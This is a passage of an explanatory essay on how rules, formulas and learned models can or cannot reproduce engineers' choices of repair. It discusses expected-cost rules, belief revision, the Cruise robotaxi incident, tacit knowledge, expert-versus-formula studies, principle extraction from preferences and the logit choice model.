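The researchers tested the tool on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems. About 87% of its top five recommendations were on the experts' reference lists, compared with 64% for the best rival. But they credit this mainly to a filter that admits only actions tagged for the type of problem found, so the result is weak evidence for the weights. The test also counted any action on the experts' list as correct, so it is closer to a measure of acceptability than of match rate.

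### Lowest expected cost

The right w rises during an audit because someone is more likely to need the logs. Choosing the repair with the lowest expected loss accounts for that probability directly. For each repair, the system lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the loss from each by its probability and adds the results.

Suppose that losing the logs is equivalent to losing 300 minutes if someone later needs them, and that the chance of this is normally 2%. The expected loss from A is then 2 + 0.02 × 300 = 8 minutes, compared with 20 for B, so A is better. During an audit the chance might be 90%, which raises the expected loss from A to 272 minutes and makes B better. In effect, the rule replaces w with the probability of needing the logs times the loss if they are gone, and it returns A when that product is below 18. The team needs no special exception for audits, or for archived logs,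 since a spare copy brings the loss close to zero.

To choose the repair with the lowest expected loss, somebody has to estimate probabilities and losses for every situation. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 minutes as equal to a certain loss of 100 minutes, although many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid the gamble. A team can give large losses more weight, but how much more is a matter of preference.

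*Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins* (Najafi and Mirzaei, 2026) compared fixed weights with expected-value rules in a simulation. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep up to date with data from the physical system it represents. The simulated twin was either healthy or in one of three faulty states, and a controller could do nothing or apply one of five corrections.

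The fixed-weight controller used TOPSIS, an established method for ranking options on several criteria. Its weights were 0.35 for gains in overall performance, 0.25 for gains in individual modules, 0.15 for correcting drift, 0.10 for stability and 0.15 for cost. TOPSIS constructs an imaginary option with the best value on every criterion and another with the worst, then ranks the real options by how close they are to the first and how far they are from the second.

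One competing method was a planner that updated the probability of each state of the twin after every reading and took the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Another was a simple written rule that applied the standard correction for a fault after two identical reports of it in a row.

| Method | Average reward | Time in healthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that always knows the true state | 99.4 | 99.5% |
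| Planner with noisy readings | 93.9 | 94.0% |
| Standard correction after two identical reports | 81.6 | 87.2% |
| TOPSIS with fixed weights | 72.9 | 81.2% |
| No correction | 66.6 | 52.5% |

TOPSIS applied the wrong action 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the planner with noisy readings. Najafi and Mirzaei blame unreliable fault labels and the lack of planning rather than the weights. The classifier recognised a noisy sensor only 21% of the time and in most other cases reported a healthy twin, and TOPSIS could not account for that uncertainty. Different weights might therefore not have helped much. Still, waiting for two identical reports worked better than TOPSIS and needed no weights.

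The planner also depended on rewards that the researchers set themselves, such as +1.0 for leaving a healthy twin alone and −0.1 for needlessly reducing a sensor's influence on it. Suppose the twin is equally likely to be healthy or to have a noisy sensor. Doing nothing has an immediate expected reward of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, while reducing the sensor's influence has an immediate expected reward of 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.30. If the reward for leaving a healthy twin alone were 1.2 instead of 1.0, doing nothing would have the higher immediate expected reward.

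When Najafi and Mirzaei varied the rewards, the ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same. But the average rewards in the table favour the planner, because they use the same numbers that it maximises. Time spent in the healthy state is a more independent comparison, and by that measure the gap between the planner and TOPSIS is smaller.

### Least change and the limits of logic

Engineers often prefer the repair that changes least, as many of those in the Microsoft survey did. To apply this as a rule, someone must first choose how to measure change, and that choice can depend on preferences. Enlarging the disk changes least if the measure is data lost, but deleting logs changes least if the measure is settings altered. In the kilobyte bug, the engineer could perhaps have made either correction in a single line. If so, counting lines would not have reflected his reason for choosing the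 higher layer, which was to leave an interface alone.

Logicians have studied least change in a more abstract form, as a rule for revising beliefs. Suppose an engineer believes that last night's backup ran (p), and that if it ran, yesterday's orders are safe (if p then q). It follows that the orders are safe (q). If something then makes her doubt q, she can't stop believing it without giving up at least one of the two premises. Giving up either one is enough, so a rule that minimizes the number of beliefs dropped ends in a tie, and logic doesn't determine which one she should drop.

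Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, built a general theory around this choice. To remove q from a set of beliefs K, their method first finds every largest part of K that doesn't imply q. "Largest" means that putting back any of the missing beliefs would bring q back. If K contains only the two premises, there are two such parts. One contains just p, and the other just "if p then q". A selection function, γ, then picks one or more of the parts, and the engineer keeps whatever the chosen parts have in common:

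K ÷ q = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ q)

Here K ⊥ q is the collection of largest parts, and K ÷ q is what remains of K after removing q. If γ picks only the part that contains p, the engineer still believes that the backup ran. If γ picks both parts, she keeps neither premise, because the parts share nothing. The full theory uses belief sets that include all their logical consequences, which makes the parts larger but leaves her with the same kind of choice.

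Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that this method covers exactly the ways of removing a belief that satisfy six basic conditions. For example, the result must not imply q, unless q is a truth of logic, and it must contain nothing new. Every selection function meets all six conditions, so two engineers can drop different premises and both comply with the theory. Always picking all the parts would avoid the need for a preference, but it would discard far more than most people would want. They also consider selection functions that follow a ranking of the parts. That ranking has to come from outside the theory, such as from what the engineer knows about how often backups fail.

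The same problem arises when a database's contents break its own rules. *Consistent Query Answers in Inconsistent Databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 1999) defines a repair as a version of the database that obeys the rules and differs from the original no more than necessary. Suppose each customer may have only one address, and customer 17 has two, one in Lisbon and one in Porto. Deleting either row is a repair, but deleting both isn't, because deleting one would have been enough. With ten such customers, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible repairs.

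Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki avoid choosing among repairs by accepting an answer to a query only if it is the same in every repair. Customer 17 has an address in every repair, but the city differs, so the database can answer whether the customer has an address but not which city it is in. That may be enough for someone who is only querying the data, but a system that has to send customer 17 a parcel needs a city.

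*Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* (Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski, 2012) adds priorities between conflicting rows, such as preferring a newer row to an older one. If the priorities cover every conflict and contain no cycles, exactly one preferred repair remains. If they cover only some conflicts, several may remain. The priorities serve the same purpose as the selection function for beliefs, and they also come from outside the data. Nothing in the two rows shows that the newer address is better, and after a faulty import it might well be worse.

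### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A written rule can also return the wrong action because it receives the wrong facts. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her too, and she ended up underneath it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from reports commissioned by Cruise. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her some 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

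After a collision, Cruise's self-driving software had to choose between ready-made actions, which is similar to choosing a repair. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, outlines the rule. The car would either pull over out of traffic or remain stationary, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a side impact led the car to pull over.

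The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, and Cruise later confirmed that this error made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

The recall report supports the view that the car should have stayed still, but attributes the mistake to the software's classification of the collision. If the software had classified it correctly, the same rule would apparently have kept the car in place. Koopman also faults the design, arguing that the car should have waited for a remote operator before moving because it had hit something its software presumed might be a person. Operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman criticises the industry's name for the state the car was trying to reach, a "minimal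 risk condition", as well. The term means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option.

Cruise changed the collision-detection software and recalled all 950 units of its driverless system. The recall report says that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October, but it doesn't give the wording of the new rule. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to add it to the driverless ones before they returned to service. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), an earlier version of the filing, estimated that without a change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, says that Cruise had by then ceased business operations and none of its software was in use on public roads.

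### Whether a finite rule can be enough

Cruise amended its rule after one unforeseen collision, just as the team with the full disk amended its score after one audit. Someone could argue that the amendments will never end, and that no finite rule can match a person in every case:

1. The circumstances that can affect which repair is best are open-ended, so nobody can list them all in advance.
2. Circumstances interact, so the effect of one depends on which others are present.
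3. New cases keep arising in which an unlisted circumstance, or an unforeseen combination, changes the person's choice.
4. A finite rule mentions a limited number of circumstances and returns the same repair whenever those are the same.
5. Therefore, for any finite rule, there will be two situations that it treats alike but in which the person would choose differently.

The full disk example shows how a list can be incomplete. If duplicate records from an import filled the disk, the engineer might prefer the rebuild, C. No value of w gives C the best score, because the formula has no term for weeks of cleanup. The team could fix this case by adding 2,400 minutes, about a working week, to A and B whenever there are duplicates, but that wouldn't cover other cases nobody has thought of.

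A rule is harder to amend when circumstances interact. Deleting logs is worse during an audit, unless an archive holds a copy that the auditors will accept in place of the originals. A rule that gives each circumstance a separate weight can't express this. It needs terms for combinations of circumstances, and twenty yes-or-no circumstances can combine in more than a million ways.

The best-known argument that rules will meet unforeseen situations comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty in general language "open texture" and thought that no drafting could remove it completely, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't settled their aims for the cases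 they didn't foresee. Whoever wrote the ban wanted a quiet park, but may never have considered whether quiet matters more than a child's game.

Engineers have the same trouble with foresight. Koopman notes that Cruise staff used terms like "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through the first crash.

Hart's point about unsettled aims also weakens the argument. If the engineer has never considered a case and has no settled preference about it, she has no existing choice that the rule could fail to match. She would have to decide when the case came up, and the rule only settles the question in advance.

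The claim that a finite rule mentions few circumstances can also be challenged, because a short rule can use a general term. "Choose the repair with the lowest expected cost" applies to both audits and archives without mentioning either. But someone without the engineer's experience might estimate the costs differently and choose another repair, in which case the rule isn't fully written down. The engineer's brain is also finite, so if she chooses reliably, some finite process produces her choices, and the argument gives no reason why a machine couldn't reproduce it. At most, the argument rules out a complete set of instructions that other people could follow.

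A more practical reply is that a rule only has to work well enough within a limited domain. A team could use the score with w set to 5 only for test servers, when no audit is under way and the logs are already archived, and pass every other full disk to a person. Many of the troublesome combinations can't occur within those limits. Hart himself thought that rules guide people well in the vast majority of cases, which are ordinary, and that doubt arises mainly in borderline ones.

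How often a rule must match the engineer's choice depends on how much harm its misses do, as well as how many there are. Suppose the rule handles 1,000 full disks a year and differs from the engineer's choice in ten. If it buys an unnecessary $200 disk each time, the company loses $2,000. But if one of the ten misses destroys irreplaceable records, a 99% match rate may be too low. The more pessimistic end of Cruise's estimate was one dangerous collision every 10 million miles, and the company still cited that finding among its reasons for taking its driverless cars off the road.

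The boundary of the domain is also a written rule, so it can fail in the same way. It is easier to write than a complete selection rule because it can err on the side of caution. Passing an easy case to the engineer takes only a few minutes of her time, which is why many rules about when a tool may act alone take this form. But a boundary works only if the system can tell which side of it a case is on. Cruise's software misclassified a collision that required the car to stay still as one that required it to pull over. Likewise, a rule against acting alone during audits won't protect the logs if nobody has told the system that an audit has begun.

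## Choices people make but cannot fully explain

Unlike the system, the engineer on duty may know about an audit because a colleague mentioned it to her. She may also weigh lost logs against lost time in a way that she couldn't explain to anyone. People call both advantages tacit knowledge, but a team can supply only the first by adding an entry to a shared calendar.

### Five claims about an unexplained choice

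A tacit choice is one that people make reliably without being able to state a rule that reproduces it. Suppose the engineer has dealt with fifty full disks and her colleagues agree with almost everything she did, but the team has no rule that would have produced the same choices. Calling her choices tacit could mean any of five things.

| Claim | On the full disk | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
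| She can't state her rule | Asked why she deleted the logs, she answers that it was obviously the safe thing to do | Somebody else follows her account and makes the same choices |
| Nobody has stated it yet | No one has gone through her fifty choices looking for a pattern | Somebody finds a rule that reproduces them |
| No finite statement of it exists | Every rule, however long, gets some future disk wrong | One finite rule or program always matches her |
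| A statement exists, but a novice can't apply it | "Delete the logs unless they look important" works for her colleagues, but a newcomer can't tell which logs look important | A newcomer follows the statement and gets her result |
| She merely has information the system lacks | She knows that the archive copied the logs at midnight, and the system can't see the archive | The system receives all her facts and still chooses differently |

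The definition requires only that the engineer can't state her rule. A colleague who watched her might work out the rule, for instance by noticing that she deletes logs when the archive is up to date and enlarges the disk otherwise. The team would then know the rule, but her choices would still be tacit because she couldn't state it herself.

An expert's inability to explain her choices doesn't show that no rule for them exists, and neither do other people's failed attempts to state one. All attempts would fail if no finite statement of a rule existed, but they might also fail because a longer or cleverer statement is needed.

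Statements that only experienced people can apply are common. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. The inspectors agreed more when they reviewed each other's work, but not when they received more rules.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described the advantage of knowing "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ships are about to sail half empty. A shipper who knows this profits because other people don't. His knowledge isn't tacit, since he could tell anyone about the ships in a sentence. Likewise, if the team connects the archive to the repair system, the system can make the engineer's choice with a simple rule. Hayek doubted that such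 facts could reach a central planner, because they are scattered and change quickly. That is less of an obstacle within one company, whose archive can report its status every minute, although nobody will log every remark an engineer overhears.

When a system picks the wrong repair, a team can investigate why by showing a second experienced engineer only the information the system was given. If the engineer also picks the wrong repair, the system probably lacks information. If the engineer picks the right one, the information was sufficient and the system lacks a way of using it.

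### Ryle, Polanyi and Collins

Philosophers have long argued about whether knowing how to do something consists of knowing facts or rules. Gilbert Ryle, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), attacked the view that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then following it. Applied to the full disk, his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the engineer acts intelligently only if she first considers a suitable rule, such as "delete whatever the archive already holds".
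2. Considering a rule is itself something she can do intelligently or stupidly. She might pick a rule that has nothing to do with full disks.
3. To consider the rule intelligently, she would first have to consider another rule, about which rules suit which faults.
4. That rule would require yet another, and so on, so she would never get as far as touching the disk.

Ryle concluded that know-how doesn't depend on consulting rules and that people often learn to do a thing well before anyone writes down how.

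Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their account, the engineer knows how to free a full disk if she knows that a particular method is a way for her to do it. They reject the regress because people can use knowledge without first considering it. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door turns it without reciting the fact. But they add that the engineer must know the fact in a practical way, and someone who has only read a description of the method may not know it in that way.

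Neither position settles whether a novice could use a written version of the engineer's rule. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the engineer knows a fact, but perhaps only as "doing it like this". If Ryle is right, whoever uses the rule must still be able to recognise when it applies. The regress is no obstacle to a computer, because its processor carries out instructions without considering them.

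Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell," a line that became a slogan for the subject. His main example is that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. He also describes a police method in which a witness assembles a likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. This lets the witness communicate much of what he knew, but he still can't say how he matched the pictures to his memory.

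In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gives a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. For a given angle of imbalance, the rider should steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this, and nobody learns to ride by reading it, because a beginner can't do the calculation while losing balance. A robot with good sensors might be able to, so a rule can be useful to a machine even if a novice can't use it.

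The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but haven't, perhaps because they keep it secret or don't realise that others need it. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on human bodies and brains, but scientists can in principle describe it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins thinks people acquire it only by taking part in that society. His example is riding a bicycle in traffic, which depends on local conventions about who gives way.

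All three kinds of knowledge could affect how the engineer deals with a full disk. If she never mentions the archive because she assumes everyone knows about it, her knowledge of it is relational. If she can recognise a failing disk from the shape of a graph, that skill is probably somatic. Her sense of how long an outage the company will tolerate is collective, and it may change the week after a competitor's outage makes the news. A team could write down the current tolerance, but somebody would have to notice when it changed.

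### How well people explain their own choices

The simplest way to learn the engineer's rule is to ask her, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that such answers are often wrong. In the psychologists' best-known study, researchers posing as market surveyors asked passers-by to judge clothing laid out in a row. In one version, 52 people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

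Nisbett and Wilson argue that people don't observe the process behind their choices. They look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and report that. Their reports are therefore accurate when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. An engineer who deletes logs because it takes two minutes will probably give that reason, but if she was also influenced by that fix being at the top of the runbook, she probably won't mention it.

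Waiting to ask people about a choice may add another error. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and then shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. An engineer who explains last night's repair at a review meeting may similarly report what they think now instead of what they thought during the repair.

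The stocking study is famous but has had little direct follow-up. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but found no research programme continuing its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptical readings of the study rest on a mistaken view of what introspection is supposed to reveal.

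In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handle email at work compared pairs of imaginary emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Participants' preferences had a correlation of about 0.6 with effort and about zero with urgency. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

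Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the 750 choices with simple weighted rules. Weights based on what people said predicted 57.7% of them, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on what people did 61.3%. Always giving the more common answer would have predicted 55.2%, so none of these rules explains much. The participants' mistake was mainly to overrate urgency rather than to overlook effort, which they ranked almost as high (2.18 against 2.06 for urgency, where 1 is the top rank).

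*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that people know more about their preferences than such results imply. It used data from 1,396 people who stated how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers. People's stated priorities didn't predict their ratings when the researchers measured those qualities with simple features of the text. But when the researchers used other participants' impressions of each AI model, people who said they cared about a quality did favour models that others saw as strong on it.

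The participants apparently knew which qualities they wanted in a text, but not which features made a text seem to have them. Similarly, the engineer may be right that she picks the least risky repair but be unable to say what makes deleting the logs look less risky than a rebuild. Her explanation would then be true, but a newcomer couldn't use it to choose a repair.

### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

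Researchers can also ignore what experts say and fit a formula to their decisions. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg looked at 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that 26 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists whose judgements they were fitted to.

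A formula can beat the person it copies because it is consistent. Write a psychologist's judgement as

J = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + e,

where the x's are test scores, the w's are the weights she implicitly gives them, and e is everything else that affects her judgement. The formula keeps the weighted sum and drops e. If e is mostly tiredness, mood and the memory of the previous patient, dropping it makes the predictions better. If e contains real insight that a weighted sum can't express, dropping it makes them worse. Goldberg's result suggests that for most of these psychologists the noise outweighed the insight.

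So a short formula can capture much of a choice that the chooser cannot fully explain. Goldberg could state good approximations of the psychologists' rules, even though the psychologists may have been unable to state the rules themselves. Chen and colleagues note that in such studies, the weights people report only partly match the weights researchers recover from their judgements.

The fitted weights don't necessarily show how an expert thinks. Dawes reports that a University of Oregon admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with how the faculty later rated them as students, in a comparison of just 23 students. Adding up test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college, with equal weights, gave 0.48. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reported that even formulas with random weights can beat human judges,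 provided every factor counts in the right direction. If such different weights all work, a formula's success is weak evidence of which ones the expert uses.

A formula that diagnoses more patients correctly than the psychologist it copies must sometimes disagree with her, and each disagreement lowers its match rate. Whether that is a fault depends on what the formula is meant to match. Similarly, a system that picks fixes should reproduce an engineer's lapses if it is meant to do what she would do at three in the morning, but not if it is meant to do what she would choose on reflection.

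The problems in these studies were much tidier than most repairs. Each psychologist saw the same set of scores for every patient, and there were many patients. A team that fixes full disks may not have enough cases. Dawes advises 15 to 20 observations per factor before trusting fitted weights over equal ones, so a formula with ten factors would need 150 to 200 cases of full disks.

A weighted sum also works best when each factor always counts in the same direction, but operational facts often don't. If a service fails just after a new release, the timing is a reason to undo the release, unless the release closed a security hole that attackers are already using.

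Most importantly, someone has to choose and record the factors that a formula uses. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long patients survived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict survival. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In the case of the full disk, a formula might weigh the harm of duplicate records better than the engineer does, but only after someone has noticed the duplicates.

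Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the formulas fitted to their judgements. But this result depended on how the inputs were prepared. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very unevenly distributed financial ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the officers whose judgements they were fitted to.

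### Polanyi's paradox and machine learning

The economist David Autor drew on Polanyi to explain which jobs computers had and hadn't taken over. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he noted that computers had replaced much routine clerical work but had made little progress with tasks that need judgement, common sense or flexibility, from managing people to cleaning rooms. The core of his argument is:

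1. People can't state the procedure they follow in such tasks.
2. To automate a task, a programmer needs a stated procedure.
3. Therefore, such tasks resist automation.

Machine learning undercut the claim that programmers need a stated procedure for a task. They still have to specify how a program learns, but the program can work out how to do the task from examples. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned partly from records of human games, and nobody had given it a rule for recognising a good move. In 2014, Autor had already described learning from human examples as computer science's way around the paradox, although he thought the remaining challenges were immense. Language models have since gone much further, and nobody wrote down the procedure they use to produce the software patches that maintainers now review.

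A system that learns from examples can match the engineer without following the same process, as long as its choice c(s) equals the engineer's choice h(s). But some tacit choices may still be hard to automate, because the system needs examples to learn from. Engineers often can't recall the alternatives they rejected, and the records rarely include them.

### Whether a network's weights are a written rule

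A trained neural network is a finite list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them. If a network always chose as the engineer does, the claim that no finite statement of her rule exists would be false.

That wouldn't make it a written rule, because someone without the engineer's experience must be able to apply a written rule and get her result. Spangher and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model with about eight billion weights. Producing a single word takes at least 16 billion multiplications and additions, which would take a person about 500 years at one per second. A newcomer could run the network on a computer, but she would be consulting the rule rather than applying it, as if she had phoned the engineer. The weights therefore resemble Polanyi's bicycle formula, in that a machine can use them but a novice can't.

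The boundary is a matter of degree. A newcomer would probably also use a computer to calculate a weighted score with thirty terms, but she could check any step by hand and work out what would happen if the price of a disk doubled. Nobody can read eight billion weights to find out whether the system would delete logs during an audit. The team would have to test the system on examples and hope that those examples resembled the real case.

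### Principles extracted from choices

Some researchers try to turn a large set of choices into text that people can read. In AI research, a "constitution" is a list of plain-language principles that a model follows when it judges answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from people's choices between pairs of answers to a constitution that explains them. They look for

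the list c, with at most n principles, that maximises agreement(p, p_M(c)),

where p is the set of choices people made and p_M(c) is the set of choices a language model M makes when it follows c.

The method first shows a language model two answers and the one a person preferred, and asks for principles that would explain the preference. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the program discards those that rarely apply or don't help reproduce the choices.

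Language models' choices already match many human preferences, so a model might reproduce people's choices without the principles. To rule this out, Findeis and colleagues reversed the choices in one dataset, so that the answers people had rejected counted as preferred. Without the principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With principles extracted from only 65 comparisons, it agreed with 66% of a new set of reversed choices. In a larger version of the test, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The principles clearly contained information about the choices. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles, so the result also depended on which model used them.

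In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence across three datasets and six language models. A model that followed the extracted principles reproduced 64.5% of new choices on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided, the figure was 60.7%. The two methods used the same principles but agreed only 73% of the time.

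Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with 81% when one model judged the same case twice. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list of principles is "not yet an executable decision rule", because it doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. "Avoid destroying data" and "restore service quickly" may both describe the engineer, but they don't determine whether she will delete the logs or enlarge the disk.

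Rewording weak principles helped somewhat. After Clifford and colleagues had a model rewrite them using examples where they had failed, the majority vote reproduced 64.6% of choices, compared with the language model's 65.5%. The two methods then agreed 78% of the time. Neither could be expected to reproduce every choice, because the choices came from many people who don't always agree.

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted a scoring guide from 70 comparisons and gave it to a small language model, which then scored 80.9% on the RewardBench2 benchmark. A model of the same size trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues infer that human preferences compress well into text. But the small model already scored about 74% without the guide, so most of its ability came from its weights, and the text added about 6.5 points.

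People can also correct a written description of their preferences. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model found a few named dimensions on which options differ, such as how emotional a film is. After each choice, the program showed the participant what it had inferred, for example that she loved emotional films, and she could confirm or change it. In experiments on films and on moral dilemmas, with about 450 people each, the named dimensions improved predictions of later choices, and the corrections improved them further. Like Polanyi's witness with the pictures of noses, people could recognise a description that they might not have produced themselves. An engineer who can't explain her choices could perhaps correct a system's guesses about them in the same way.

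### How much written criteria capture

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's preferences can be put into words. They collected real decisions about 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including which papers a conference accepted, which jokes readers voted for and which code changes maintainers merged. For each of 42 tasks, they compared three ways of predicting the decision. The first used only checks that a program can carry out. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and decisions.

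They scored each method by how often it ranked a chosen text above one that people hadn't chosen, so that 0.5 is guessing. The share of the predictable preference that words and programs capture is then

(score with written criteria − 0.5) ÷ (score of the trained model − 0.5).

For short stories on Reddit, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. Measured above 0.5, the criteria achieved 0.165 ÷ 0.292, or about 57%, of the model's score. More criteria would barely have helped. Going from 8 to 144 raised the score only from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 0.668. Removing misleading clues, such as a story's genre, lowered the trained model's score towards 0.73, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

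Written criteria did better in more technical fields. They captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The gap ranged from 8% to 28% across individual coding tasks. Criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of the preference in readers' votes on jokes, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Intuition may therefore be a poor guide to which choices people cannot fully explain.

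The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). This fits Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to groups, although other differences between the tasks could also explain it. Spangher and colleagues claim only that several other explanations, such as badly worded criteria or weak judges, don't account for the gap. They don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge.

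The 85% is a share of what one trained model could predict, not a match rate. If that model predicts poorly, even a score of 100% would leave most choices unexplained. A better model might also find more patterns in the decisions that no criterion covers.

The criteria also do not amount to a written rule. For merged code changes, the most useful program checks were that the change broke no passing tests and fixed failing ones. The most useful written criteria were that the message explained what had changed and why, was clearly structured and linked to the reported issue, and that the change had a single purpose and was easy to review. A language model can apply these because it has read a vast amount of code and discussion of it. A newcomer would have to learn what maintainers count as a single purpose.

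## Learning the choice from examples of human decisions

A program can learn which repair people prefer from their past decisions, without anyone writing the rule down first, much as a newcomer to a project learns the maintainers' preferences largely by watching which changes they accept. This requires records of what people chose and a model that uses the features of each repair to estimate the chance that a person picks it.

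### The basic model

The usual model gives each repair r a score u(r), which is higher for repairs the person favours. The chance that she picks r is

P(r) = exp(u(r)) ÷ (the sum of exp(u) over all repairs in the valid set),

where exp(u) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power u. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the chances add up to 100%.

We can compute u from the weighted score for the full disk, which counted minutes, dollars and a penalty w for destroying data. Lower scores were better, so u has to fall as the score rises. Let w be 10, and let u be the negative of the score, divided by 10.

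| Repair | Score | u | exp(u) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete old logs | 12 | −1.2 | 0.301 | 69% |
| B: enlarge the disk | 20 | −2.0 | 0.135 | 31% |
| C: rebuild from last night's backup | 190 | −19.0 | 0.000000006 | Almost 0% |

In the model, the engineer's choice can vary from one time to the next because of haste, mood or facts that nobody recorded. Dividing the score by a smaller number makes her choices in the model more predictable, and dividing by 1 would raise the chance of A to 99.97%.

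A program infers the scores from the choices people made. Suppose the engineer deleted the logs for seven full disks out of ten and enlarged the other three. The program tries different values of w and keeps the one that makes this record most probable, which is about 9.5. A real system may replace the three-term score with hundreds of features or a neural network, but it is fitted the same way.

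The system then has to use these chances to choose a repair. In the table's example, always choosing the repair with the highest u would match the engineer's choice 69% of the time, while choosing at random in proportion to the chances would match it only 57% (0.69² + 0.31²).

### Duplicate options

Now suppose the system's list contains two ways of deleting the old logs, one by typing a command and one through a control panel. They take the same time and have the same effect, so both have a u of −1.2. The sum of the exponentials rises from 0.436 to 0.738, and the predicted chance of B falls from 31% to 18%, although nothing about the engineer has changed.

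The drop follows from an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between the chances of two options stays the same whatever else is on the list. Deleting logs by command is 2.2 times as likely as enlarging the disk on either list, and using the control panel is as likely as using the command.

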